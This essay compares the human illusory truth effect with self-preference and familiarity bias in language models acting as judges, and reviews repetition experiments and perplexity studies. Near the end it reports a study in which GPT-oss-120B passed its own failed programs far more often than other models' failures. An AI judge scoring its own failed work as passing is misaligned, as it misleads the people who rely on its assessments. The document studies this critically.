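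People make similar inferences about products and texts. Shoppers sometimes value a product less when its advertisement is easy to read, presumably because they take ease as a sign that the product is common. A reader may attribute an easy text to a skilled writer or, as Winkielman and colleagues point out, to an unintelligent one.

Whether people like what is easy to process also depends on their goals. Someone who enjoys ambiguous films may be disappointed by one that is easy to follow, and people in an exploratory frame of mind can prefer unusual patterns to typical ones. Ease can also draw attention to something unwelcome. People evaluate a face typical of the category "criminal" more negatively than a less typical face, even though the typical one is easier to classify.

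These exceptions make the theory more realistic but harder to refute. A researcher can explain either a rise or a fall in ratings by saying that people took ease as a good or a bad sign. The childhood experiment avoids this problem because the researchers supplied the interpretation in advance. Anyone who applies the theory to language models should likewise say beforehand whether they expect predictable text to receive higher or lower marks, and for which task.

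### Recognition and coherence

A person may also believe a statement because they remember seeing or hearing it before. Unkelbach and Stahl treat this recollection as a separate, controlled process that adds to the automatic effect of ease. A vaguer sense of familiarity is harder to separate from ease, because repetition usually increases both. Outside the laboratory, familiarity can be a sensible cue to truth. *Illusory implications* explains that having heard a claim before suggests that somebody asserted it, and people generally try to say true things. In an experiment, the familiarity may come from a quiz that mixes true and false statements, in which case it is not evidence of truth.

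If seeing a statement only made its topic easier to process or more familiar, it should raise truth ratings for both the statement and its opposite. But in a 2017 study by Unkelbach and Rom, participants responded faster to statements that contradicted something they had seen earlier than to entirely new statements, yet judged the contradictions less true. If response speed is a fair measure of ease, ease alone can't explain this result. Unkelbach and Rom propose instead that a statement seems true when it fits with the related references a person has in memory. Reading a claim once adds references that support the claim and conflict with its opposite.

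That experiment had only 89 participants, and nobody warned them that some statements might be false, so they may simply have trusted what they read. *Illusory implications* included such a warning in three experiments with 1,020 participants. Participants read false premises such as "No U.S. astronauts have died since the Challenger explosion in 1986", and were later asked about different statements, including the true one that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003. To connect the two, a reader has to infer that Columbia carried astronauts, that they would have died and that 2003 came after 1986.

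People gave lower truth ratings to statements that contradicted a premise they had seen, and higher ratings to statements that followed from one. The effect was small. In the first two experiments it multiplied or divided the odds of a "true" answer by about 1.3, and in the first and third the main estimate was barely distinguishable from zero. The researchers also estimated whether seeing a premise raised ratings of related statements in general, as ease or familiarity should. That estimate was slightly positive in each experiment, but compatible with no effect. The researchers had chosen premises that shared few concepts with the later statements, so ease could still matter when people see the same statement twice.

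Both processes may operate, but at different times. In 2015, Garcia-Marques and colleagues showed people statements such as "crocodiles sleep with their eyes closed". Right afterwards, these people were less likely than others to accept the opposite claim. A week later, they were more likely to accept either the original statement or its opposite. They had probably forgotten the claim itself but still found its subject familiar.

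### What each explanation would require of a model

The feeling-of-ease explanation would apply to a model only if the model had an internal state that reflected how well it predicted a text and that influenced its verdict. This state need not be conscious, since ease can apparently affect people without their feeling it. Low perplexity alone doesn't show that a model has such a state. One is possible in principle, because a model that has read a text can draw on its calculations at every earlier word, but it may not use them to grade the text.

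The learned-cue explanation works only if predictable text was usually the better text in training. If the explanation is right, training a judge on examples in which the more predictable answer is always worse should weaken or reverse its preference for predictable text, as happened with Unkelbach's participants.

Recognizing a statement requires a trace of the earlier encounter with it. When a statement appears twice in one conversation, the first appearance is still part of the text the model is processing, so repetition within a conversation is the closest match to the human experiments. Between conversations, a model without added memory keeps no record of what it wrote. It might still identify its own style, but that doesn't require having seen the text before, just as a person can identify a friend's style in a letter they have never read.

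Of these explanations, coherence requires the fewest additional mechanisms in a model. The weights that lead a model to write a claim also affect whether it accepts that claim when it reads it. A model acting as a judge could therefore favour its own answers, including wrong ones, because it agrees with them. This would look like self-preference but would depend on content instead of wording. An answer would keep its advantage if it were reworded to be less predictable without changing its meaning, and a smoothly worded sentence that contradicted what the model had learned would get a low mark. Agreement and perplexity are hard to separate in ordinary text, because a model that has learned a fact usually finds statements of it more predictable than denials.

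### From training to judgement

The familiarity hypothesis needs to explain how training could make a judge's scores rise with predictability. The first step is well established. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights to make the words that actually come next more probable, which directly lowers the perplexity of text that resembles the training material.

Developers then usually train the model on preferences by having people or other models compare answers and adjusting the weights to make the preferred kind more probable. Low perplexity therefore now partly reflects approval. If the people comparing answers favour text that they find easy, the model may learn to write text that is easy for people and predictable for itself. This is conjecture, but there is related evidence for one feature of style. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in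 Humans and Large Language Models*, report that people's preferences are biased against answers that express uncertainty, and suggest that training on such preferences may be one reason models seldom express it.

The link between a text's predictability and the marks it receives is the most speculative step. A model judging two texts normally reads both and then assigns probabilities to possible verdicts, such as "A" or "B". The probability that it answers "A" differs from the probability it assigns to text A. The familiarity hypothesis requires a favourable verdict to become more likely as the text becomes more predictable, but the judging procedure doesn't guarantee this. A model might learn the connection from raters' choices, or from reviews in its training text that praise clear prose, but both suggestions are conjecture.

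Even if models did give higher marks to more predictable answers, ease might not be the reason. Training might instead teach a model both to write in a certain way and to reward answers written that way, as in the explanation Wataoka and colleagues offered for the blue-items case.

### Where the correspondence weakens

The table sets out the comparison link by link.

| Link | People | Language models | Status of the link in models |
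| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of ease | Earlier encounters, clear print, rhyme, common phrases | Training, and the text that comes before the passage | Follows from how models work |
| Registering ease | A feeling, or monitoring without awareness | Possibly internal traces of how well the model predicted each word | Conjecture |
| Moving from ease to a judgement | Misreading the cause of the feeling, or a learned link with truth | Possibly an association from training | Conjecture |
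| Correcting for ease | Discounting an irrelevant cause | No evident counterpart | Open |

Nobody has established that language models have a feeling of ease. Psychologists would class such a feeling as a metacognitive experience, a subjective state, such as confidence, that arises while someone works on a task. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on whether models can monitor their own processing and found it unclear whether they genuinely do so or even imitate it. Steyvers and Peters note that people are thought to form confidence by separately assessing their own thinking, which models may not do unless a prompt asks them to.

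Steyvers and Peters also report that the probabilities a model assigns to its answers distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence it states in words. A model can therefore contain information about its own uncertainty that its explicit judgements don't fully reflect. The same may be true of information about how predictable a text was.

The source of ease also differs between people and models. A model's familiarity with its own style is in its weights, which stay the same between conversations unless developers retrain it. This familiarity should not fade with time, as the repetition effect can in people, or grow each time the model reads the same text in a new conversation. But human ease can also come from long experience. In 2020, Zhang and Schwarz reported that people were more likely to believe new claims that used words that often occur together in the language.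 That effect resembles a preference for low perplexity more closely than the standard repetition effect does.

Low perplexity may also indicate real quality, because a good model assigns high probability to good answers. But its typical mistakes are also probable, so a judge that relied on predictability could do well on average and still miss those mistakes.

Finally, a model has no evident counterpart to the student who notices the faint toner. To discount the ease of its own text, it would have to detect that the text was unusually predictable, attribute this to having written it, and lower its mark by a suitable amount. Steyvers and Peters cite evidence that models are worse than people at separating their own beliefs from a speaker's, which suggests that models would struggle to identify the right cause. But Steyvers and Peters also cite work in which models predicted their own behaviour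 better than that of other models, so models may have special access to facts about themselves.

An experimenter could give a model judge an explanation for the ease by telling it that it wrote one of the answers and may find that answer easier to process. If the judge then discounted the ease, it would lower its marks most for the text it found most predictable. If it lowered all its marks equally, it would only have become stricter.

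### People also overvalue what they make

The IKEA effect, people's tendency to value a product more when they have assembled it themselves, may be a better human counterpart to self-preference than the illusory truth effect is. Winkielman and colleagues mention it as a case in which effort raises value, so it can't be another example of ease improving a judgement.

An essayist may judge her own essay too generously because she knows she wrote it or because she finds it easy to reread. These two explanations, ownership and ease, make different predictions only when someone is wrong about who wrote a text. If ownership explains self-preference, a model acting as judge should favour any text it identifies as its own. Falsely labelling another model's text as the judge's should raise its mark, and the judge's own text should get no advantage if it is unlabelled and the judge doesn't identify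 it. Perplexity should matter only as a clue to authorship. If ease explains self-preference, perplexity should affect the marks and labels should not.

The ownership comparison also has problems. The IKEA effect concerns work that people really did, so it is weak evidence that merely believing they wrote a text is enough to make people value it more. Effort also doesn't always add value. Winkielman and colleagues describe a study in which participants chose between money and a mug they had to climb stairs to get. More climbing made the mug more attractive to some people and less attractive to others.

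It is hard to say what effort would mean for a language model, which does much the same calculations whether it is writing a word or reading it. If a label saying which model wrote a text changes the score a model gives it, the model may be reproducing how people write about their own work, or it may associate the named model with good answers. A label effect would therefore show that ease is not the whole explanation, but it would not show that the model values a text for being its own.

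## Repetition experiments run on language models

A language model can take much the same test as Hasher's students, reading some statements and then rating the truth of those and some new ones. The interval between first exposure and rating is harder to reproduce, because a model without added memory keeps nothing from earlier conversations. Researchers have therefore put both in a single prompt or conversation, which introduces other reasons why a model might treat a repeated statement differently.

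### A human experiment adapted for a model

In early 2023, Griffin and colleagues ran a repetition experiment on text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They considered training the model further on the statements, but thought this would be more like learning facts at school than taking part in an experiment, so they used two prompts instead. In the first, the model rated 32 statements, each on a six-point scale for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (how sad or cheerful the statement was). The second prompt listed those statements with the model's ratings, then asked it to rate another 32 statements, half of which were repeated from the first prompt.

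The researchers simulated 1,000 participants in this way and gave the same sequences to 1,000 people online. The 100 statements, which the researchers wrote themselves, ranged from the plausible ("Harrison and Harrison Ltd make pipe organs") to the absurd ("Gravity is a social construct").

When the first task was not about truth, seeing a statement earlier raised its truth rating by 0.54 points in the model and 0.26 in people, for statements in the middle of the scale. Ratings of interest, importance and sentiment did not change reliably in either, so the pattern fits the illusory truth effect better than the mere exposure effect.

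When the first task was to rate truth, truth ratings did not rise in either the model or people. The two results may have different causes, because the recap included the model's earlier truth rating, which it could repeat, while people had to remember theirs.

The effect also varied more from statement to statement in the model than in people. Some of the model's ratings were strange to begin with. Its average rating for "Spiders have exactly six legs" was 6.0, or "definitely true", while people's average was 2.0. Griffin and colleagues could not be sure that statements written by other researchers would produce the same result.

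### Five simulated news feeds

Bouleimen and colleagues used the same 100 statements to test four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, Gemma-3-4b-it, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The last three have roughly 4, 8 and 7 billion weights, respectively. The researchers chose small models because their speed suits simulations with many agents.

Each model played a Twitter/X user who read five news feeds of four posts each in one conversation. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. The model could reshare a post, comment on it or do nothing. It then rated four claims, the repeated one and three it had not seen, on a seven-point scale for truth, importance, interest or sentiment.

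The researchers made ten versions of the feeds for each statement, with different surrounding posts, and ran every version three times. They tested three of the models at two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. They collected 336,000 ratings in total.

To describe the effect of repetition, they fitted a straight line for each model and rating scale:

r′ = r + offset + (r − 4) × tilt

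Here r is a statement's average rating when the model had not seen it before, and r′ is its average after repetition. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so the offset is the predicted change for a statement that starts there. The tilt describes how that change depends on the starting point. For Gemma's truth ratings at the higher temperature, the offset was 0.868 and the tilt −0.365. The formula predicts these gains:

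- from a starting rating of 2: 0.868 + (2 − 4) × (−0.365) = 1.60
- from a starting rating of 6: 0.868 + (6 − 4) × (−0.365) = 0.14

Repetition mostly raised the truth ratings of statements that Gemma would otherwise have called false. A ceiling effect doesn't seem to explain this, because leaving out statements with starting ratings above 6 barely changed the estimates. Griffin and colleagues used the same kind of formula and also found negative tilts for truth, −0.18 in GPT-3 and −0.15 in people.

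Bouleimen and colleagues also fitted one statistical model to all the ratings, because separate lines can't show whether repetition raised truth ratings more than the other ratings. The table gives the model's estimates of the average difference between repeated and new statements, in points on the seven-point scale.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
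| Gemma-3-4b-it | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

The researchers interpret Gemma's results as illusory truth because its truth ratings rose most. They interpret Qwen's as mere exposure because its importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly but its ratings on the other three scales fell, which fits neither description. GPT-5-nano's truth and importance ratings did not change reliably, but it rated repeated posts as less interesting.

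The difference between Gemma and Qwen is less clear than these labels suggest. Gemma's ratings rose on all four scales, and Qwen's truth ratings rose more than twice as much as its sentiment ratings. Gemma also looks less distinctive when compared by offset, the rise for a statement at the midpoint. Its offsets for truth and importance were 0.87 and 0.88 at the higher temperature, and 0.92 and 0.82 at the lower one. Gemma's average gains on these two scales differ more, apparently because the statements started lower on truth than on importance, and its low ratings rose more than its high ones.

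The 336,000 ratings also amount to fewer independent observations. The models gave practically the same ratings each time they received the same feeds, so the three runs provide little more evidence than one would. Repetition, the choice of model and the rating scale together explained only 6.4% of the variation in ratings. The particular set of feeds explained about 25%, as much as the statement being rated.

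The task allows two explanations that don't involve ease of processing. A model playing a social media user may imitate how such users respond to claims they keep seeing. It may also keep its ratings consistent with its own earlier actions. In an example conversation the researchers published, the model twice reshared the claim that a few women have tetrachromatic vision, then rated its truth a 5. Resharing a post isn't quite the same as endorsing it, but a model could easily treat it as an endorsement.

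### A false statement given twice

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested how models answer when a prompt contradicts what they learned in training. A prompt might state that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for Poland's capital. Their repetition test used Pythia, a family of research models without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. For each of 2,000 prompts, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the true and false capitals.

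The table shows how often the false capital was more probable after a single statement. It also gives the results when the researchers inserted "not", so that the prompt correctly denied that London was Poland's capital.

| Size of Pythia model (weights) | After one false statement | After one denial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 160 million | 96% | 97% |
| 410 million | 89% | 81% |
| 1 billion | 84% | 68% |
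| 1.4 billion | 47% | 27% |
| 2.8 billion | 29% | 9% |
| 6.9 billion | 54% | 23% |
| 12 billion | 51% | 9% |

A second copy of the false statement raised the figure to between 85% and 97% for every model size. The increase was especially large for the model with 2.8 billion weights, which had favoured the true capital in most cases after one copy. Four or eight copies made little further difference.

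The curve resembles the one for human truth ratings, with a large early rise and little change afterwards. But the models were continuing a text, not judging whether the statement was true. A text that has twice named London as the capital of Poland may well do so again, so "London" could be a good prediction of the next word even if the model contains the correct fact.

The smallest model favoured the false capital just as often when the prompt said that the city was *not* the capital, which suggests that it was mostly responding to the city's name. In the larger models, the denial made the false answer much less likely, so they were using at least some of the sentence's meaning.

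Other changes to the prompt can also have as large an effect as a second copy. Adding about 100 words on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised how often the 2.8-billion-weight model favoured the false capital from 29% to 93%. Similar filler had the opposite effect on many models outside the Pythia family. Rewording the question could change how often a model gave the remembered answer by up to 95 percentage points. A repetition test on one model family with one question format is therefore a poor guide to other models.

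### Copying from the context

Models tend to reuse words that are already in front of them, a tendency that researchers call contextual entrainment. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses it as a change in log-probability. If q is a question, c is some text placed before it and w is a word in that text, the change is

Δ = log p(w | c, q) − log p(w | q)

where p(w | q) is the probability of w as the next word after the question alone. A positive Δ means that the added text made its own word more likely. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), experiments on GPT-2 XL and four Llama models found such increases even when the added text consisted of random words. False statements had a larger effect than random words did, so meaning also plays a part.

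Repeating a whole sentence makes the increase much larger. In an example from *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), several copies of the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. The perplexity of that word therefore fell from about 33 to about 1. Ten copies of a sentence made it much more probable in every model tested.

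*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports that repeating a sentence usually raises its probability more if the model already assigned it a high probability. If this holds in newer models, repeating a passage should usually increase its predictability more when it is in the model's own style than when it is unfamiliar.

Copying is a strong rival explanation for the Pythia results, because the answer was a word in the prompt. It explains less about the news feed experiment, where the model answered with a number from 1 to 7. Copying words from a post about tetrachromatic vision, for example, would not produce a 5. Copying could still affect ratings when the prompt includes earlier ratings, as it did with the recap that Griffin and colleagues used.

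### Paraphrases and independent documents

Rewording a claim each time it appears makes exact copying less useful. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, compared paraphrases of one document with documents from different web pages. The test used 200 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether the diamond industry helps the economies of mining regions. Naphade recorded each model's initial answer, then added up to ten documents that argued against it, stopping if the answer changed.

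| Model | Answer changed, independent documents | Answer changed, paraphrases of one document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Paraphrases changed more answers than independent documents did in all four models, but answers that changed did so after an average of 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 independent documents. In Llama, one or two independent documents were more effective than the same number of paraphrases, but paraphrases became more effective as the number grew.

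Naphade likens this to the illusory truth effect. But the comparison between paraphrases and independent documents is hard to interpret, because the two sets differed in more than independence. A GPT-4o model wrote the paraphrases, while the independent documents were passages from web pages, and an automated rating classed about three quarters of the passages in the full collection as weak evidence. One passage supposedly arguing that diamond mining does not help local economies was only a reference to a journal article. Four clear paraphrases of a decent argument may well be more persuasive than four independent passages of which only one makes a decent argument.

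On some questions, the test may also have used more paraphrases than independent documents, because the collection has only four or five passages on each side of an average question, while a model can write any number of paraphrases. If so, the paraphrases had more chances to change the answer. A fairer test would have the same model rewrite both sets and use equal numbers of each.

Repetition mattered less when the prompt already contained one document on each side. The models changed their answers less often, and Llama gave relatively more weight to independent documents. In some cases with smaller models, paraphrases still had a stronger effect than independent documents.

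### Why repetition in a prompt is different

In most human experiments, people can't see the first list when they rate the statements, so they may find a statement easy to read without remembering why. In all the model experiments described here, the earlier text was still in the prompt when the model answered. The model could use that text directly, without needing anything like a feeling of ease. The closest human equivalent would be a person rating statements with the first list in view.

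Repetition can also look like corroboration. Suppose, for illustration, that a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and a document supporting it is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One document raises the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of about 67%. Four independent documents each double the odds, raising them to 16:1, or about 94%. But four paraphrases of one document should still give 67%, because all the evidence comes from one source.

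A model that puts the probability at 0.94 after reading four paraphrases has counted one source four times. This is an error about where the evidence came from, and it doesn't depend on how easy the documents were to process. Naphade's prompts omitted the documents' sources and dates, so the models had little to help them avoid it. The news feed experiment also didn't identify who had posted each claim, so a model could take five appearances as a sign that several people believed it.

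Repetition in a dialogue can also pressure a model to agree. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) compared plain restatement of an answer with more elaborate persuasion over three turns. Restatement moved open models from a right answer to a wrong one 76% of the time, and appeals to evidence did so 74% of the time. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the averages were 32% and 41%. An open model may change its answer because the other party keeps insisting, even if repetition has not made that party's answer more believable.

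Repetition across days could affect a model only if the exposure changed its weights. The nearest existing evidence comes from reward models, which developers train to score answers and then use to train other models. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined how ten reward models scored individual words in response to prompts about the "best", "greatest" or "worst" thing. More common English words tended to receive higher scores in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". The researchers liken this pattern to the mere exposure effect.

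Positive words are also more common in English, which could explain some of this. After adjustment for this, the link remained in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but appeared in eight for "worst". The evidence is therefore mixed, and it concerns scores for single words, not belief in repeated claims. A word's frequency in English is also only a rough guide to how often it appeared in a model's training data.

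### Perplexity as the missing link

None of the four main experiments tested whether repetition raised ratings by lowering perplexity. Griffin and colleagues suggested that a model's internal activity might contain cues that it had already processed a statement, and that these cues could affect its truth ratings, but they did not look for them. Bouleimen and colleagues left the mechanism to later work. Fouilhé and colleagues measured probabilities only for the two possible answers, and their models never rated the statements. Naphade studied changes in answers but did not trace their cause inside the models.

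These experiments can't establish that a model's ratings respond to ease of processing. Repetition probably lowered the perplexity of the statements, but it also gave the model words to copy, apparent corroboration and sometimes a record of its own earlier actions. Any of these could have changed the ratings.

The results count against a simple version of the fluency explanation, in which lower perplexity is enough to make any model rate a statement as truer. Showing a post five times in the news feed experiment very likely made it more predictable to all four models, given how consistently repetition has this effect elsewhere. Yet truth ratings rose by about one point in Gemma and Qwen, by a tenth of a point in Llama and not at all in GPT-5-nano. Models might learn to interpret ease of processing differently, as people can, but that would need separate evidence.

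A next step would be to record each statement's perplexity just before the model rates it, and check whether statements that become more predictable also gain more in truth ratings. Five copies may be too many for this test, because the model might predict every repeated statement almost perfectly, leaving little variation in perplexity to compare with the ratings. One or two copies would probably work better.

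A stronger test would change the apparent evidence while keeping the wording nearly the same. The five feeds could attribute the repeated post to one account or to five. Its words would be about equally predictable either way, so a higher truth rating with five accounts would suggest that the model treats them as corroboration. Researchers could also have the feeds deny a claim five times before the model rates it. The denials would make most of the claim's words more predictable while giving the model a reason to reject it. The model should rate the claim as truer than a new one if ease of processing drives the rating, but as less true if it is using what the posts assert.

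Even a clear effect of ease in these tests would not be enough to establish the familiarity hypothesis. Repeated text is predictable because the same words appeared earlier in the prompt, whereas a model's own writing is usually predictable to it because of its weights. A judge might respond to only one source of predictability, so researchers also need to test text that the judge has not just read.

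## Studies that correlate perplexity with judges' ratings

Researchers can test a judge on text it has not just read by taking a large set of existing answers, calculating how well the judge predicts each one, and checking whether its ratings rise as perplexity falls. Most of the evidence for the familiarity hypothesis comes from studies of this kind.

### The origin of the hypothesis

Wataoka and colleagues proposed the familiarity hypothesis in a paper posted in 2024 and revised in 2025. They used 33,000 dialogues from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. Eight of the models that wrote these answers also served as judges: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

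Each judge read a question and two answers, explained its view and then named the better answer, A or B. Nobody told it who had written them. The researchers took the probabilities that the judge assigned to the two verdicts and calculated a score:

score of A = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

They ran every comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and averaged the scores, because judges often favour the answer in a particular position.

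To measure self-preference, they adapted a definition of fairness called equal opportunity. In hiring, it requires that qualified candidates from every group have the same chance of being accepted. Here the human vote decides which answer is "qualified", and the groups are the judge's own answers and everyone else's:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | voter preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer | voter preferred that one)

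A judge that agrees with voters equally often in both cases scores 0. One that always picks its own answer scores 1, and one that never does scores −1. These are the counts for GPT-4:

| | GPT-4 picked its own answer | GPT-4 picked the other answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voter preferred GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 |
| Voter preferred the other answer | 160 | 118 |

GPT-4 agreed with 1,852 of the 1,960 votes in its favour (about 0.945) but only 118 of the 278 votes against it (about 0.425). The difference, 0.520, was the highest score of the eight judges. Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b also had clearly positive scores. The other five scores were fairly close to zero, and three were slightly negative, meaning that those judges undervalued their own answers.

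A judge can score high on this measure without favouring its own answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-4 judges 1,000 comparisons without error, that its own answer is better in 900 of them, and that voters pick the worse answer one time in ten. Voters then prefer GPT-4's answer 820 times, and GPT-4 agrees with 810 of those votes (99%). They prefer the other answer 180 times, but half of those votes are errors, so GPT-4 agrees with only 90 (50%). Its bias score is therefore 0.49, even though it made no mistakes. If its own answers were better in only 100 of the 1,000 comparisons, its score would be −0.49.

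Voters' errors may therefore explain some of GPT-4's high score and some of the weaker models' negative scores. They are unlikely to explain everything, since GPT-3.5-Turbo was also a strong model for its time and scored close to zero.

### Predictable answers win more often

Wataoka and colleagues then tested whether perplexity could explain the judges' choices. They followed the same steps for each of the six open models:

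1. Calculate the judge's perplexity on both answers, given the user's question.
2. Subtract one perplexity from the other.
3. Group the comparisons by the size of this difference.
4. In each group, count how often the judge picked answer A and how often human voters did.

Most of the judges picked an answer more often when it was the more predictable one. The only clear exception was stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b. There may have been another, dolly-v2-12b, but the paper's text and a caption contradict each other about it. Human voters also tended to prefer answers with lower perplexity, but four of the judges did so more strongly. Several newer Llama models, which the researchers added later, also responded to perplexity more than voters did.

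In the comparison most relevant to self-preference, Wataoka and colleagues separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs that did not. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge's own answers won about as often as other models' answers, except with dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b. The researchers took this to mean that judges respond to perplexity, not authorship.

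The comparison holds perplexity fixed but not quality. If a weak model's answers are usually worse than other answers to which it assigns the same perplexity, an impartial judge should pick them less often. Equal win rates would then suggest self-preference. The researchers could have checked this with their human votes, but they used them only in the earlier comparison between judges and voters.

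The judges with perplexity data were also poorly suited to explaining self-preference. They did not include GPT-4, the most biased judge, and only two of the six open models had a clearly positive bias score. Another, oasst-pythia-12b, had lower perplexity on its own answers than on others, and perplexity affected its judgments more than voters' judgments. The familiarity hypothesis therefore predicts a positive bias score, but the model's score was negative, although voting errors may have hidden a positive one. The Llama models can't be used to test the hypothesis because the dataset contained no human votes on their answers.

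Voting errors could also make judges look too sensitive to perplexity. If the more predictable answer is better 70% of the time and voters are wrong one time in ten, they will pick it 66% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). A perfect judge would pick it 70% of the time, so its choices would follow perplexity more closely than the voters' choices do, but only because it makes fewer mistakes.

### The same pattern without the judge's own text

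Two other papers from 2024 reported that judges favour predictable text, without looking at self-preference. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, used 16 machine-written summaries of each of 100 news articles. The collection predates GPT-4, so none of the summaries were its own. GPT-4 and human experts both rated them, and the researchers calculated the average perplexity of the summaries that received each rating. These are the results for relevance, meaning how well a summary selects the important content:

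| Rating | Summaries rated by GPT-4 | Summaries rated by experts | Source articles, GPT-4's ratings | Source articles, experts' ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8.42 | 7.53 | 8.51 | 7.94 |
| 2 | 7.53 | 7.14 | 7.79 | 7.53 |
| 3 | 7.33 | 6.73 | 7.90 | 7.67 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.42 | 7.75 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.51 | 6.26 | 6.84 | 7.58 |

Summaries that experts rated highly also had lower perplexity, so low perplexity seems to have some validity as a cue to relevance. But perplexity falls more than twice as much from the lowest rating to the highest for GPT-4 (2.91) as for the experts (1.27). Stureborg and colleagues call this familiarity bias and compare it to the mere exposure effect.

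Part of this contrast may come from how the raters used the scale. At least for factual consistency, experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5, while GPT-4 was much stricter. The summaries GPT-4 rated highest were therefore a narrower selection, which could make their average more extreme.

The last two columns of the table show that GPT-4 gave its top ratings to summaries of articles that were themselves more predictable, while the experts' ratings show no such pattern. GPT-4's ratings may therefore partly reflect subject matter, such as familiar topics or simple news stories, rather than how predictable the summary's wording is.

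Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, measured the same tendency by looking at where judges and people disagree. For each text, they took the log-probability that a model assigned to it and the gap between the judge's score and the human score, then calculated the rank correlation:

bias = correlation of log p(text | input) with (judge's score − human score)

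A positive value means that the judge rates probable texts higher than people do. On sentences that described structured data, the value was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama2-13B. On corrections of grammatical errors, the values were 0.43 and 0.21.

Unlike perplexity, the log-probability of a whole text falls with every extra word. A positive value of Ohi and colleagues' measure could therefore also result from judges rating long sentences more harshly than people do.

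OpenAI did not provide GPT-3.5's probabilities, so the researchers used Llama2-13B's instead. Stureborg and colleagues similarly used an older GPT-3 model to calculate perplexity for GPT-4. Yet GPT-3.5's verdicts followed Llama's probabilities more closely than Llama's own verdicts did. GPT-3.5 may be the more biased judge, but the result may also mean that judges favour text that is predictable to most language models. That preference would explain self-preference only if a judge's own text were also predictable to other models. Under the familiarity hypothesis, however, a judge responds to what is predictable to that judge in particular.

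Ohi and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias. They chose eight examples in which the judge most overrated probable texts or underrated improbable ones, compared with human raters, and put them in the prompt with the human scores. For the data descriptions, Llama's bias fell from 0.17 to 0.02 and GPT-3.5's from 0.38 to 0.32. The correlation between GPT-3.5's scores and human scores rose from 0.48 to 0.58. This resembles the experiments in which Unkelbach taught people to treat ease of processing as a sign of falsehood. But the judges may have learned something more general about how people score these texts.

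### Comparing texts of similar perplexity

If low perplexity fully explains self-preference, a judge should stop favouring its own text when all the texts it judges are about equally predictable. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with judges that answered yes-or-no questions about an output, such as whether a program passes a given test. For two of the three benchmarks, a computer could determine the right answers, so the standard of quality did not depend on human taste.

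They counted how often a judge passed an output on a requirement that it had actually failed, and compared the judge's own outputs with those of unrelated models:

ratio = (share of the judge's own failures that it passes) / (average share for unrelated models' failures)

As a judge, GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, passed 115 (19.9%) of its own 578 failed solutions to a programming benchmark. It passed an average of 3.3% of unrelated models' failed solutions, so the ratio was about 6, where 1 would mean no self-preference. Passing a failed solution means accepting a false claim about what a program does, which is closer to the illusory truth effect than giving a generous mark for style.

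For each of the nine judges with available perplexities, Pombal and colleagues divided the outputs of all twelve models into quarters by how predictable they were to that judge. The table shows the combined ratios for the most predictable quarter.

| Benchmark | What the judge checks | Ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | Simple instructions, such as using no commas | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.03 |
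| HealthBench | Criteria for medical advice | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.06 |
| LiveCodeBench | Whether a program passes its tests | 1.48 | 1.10 to 2.61 |

The ratios for HealthBench and LiveCodeBench remain above 1, and Pombal and colleagues conclude that controlling for perplexity does not eliminate self-preference. The IFEval result is compatible with the familiarity hypothesis, but there was little bias to explain on that benchmark, since seven of the nine judges had ratios of 1.12 or less before the researchers grouped the outputs. The HealthBench ratio is very close to 1, and the benchmark's reference answers come from a majority vote of five models, four of which were among the nine judges.

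The programming result is the strongest evidence against the hypothesis, but a quarter of all outputs can cover a wide range of perplexity. A judge's own programs may still be more predictable than the others in that quarter, in which case the comparison removes only part of the difference in perplexity. The other quarters contain too few of the judge's own outputs to settle the question. In the third quarter, for example, the programming ratio was 17.63, with an interval from 0 to 44.

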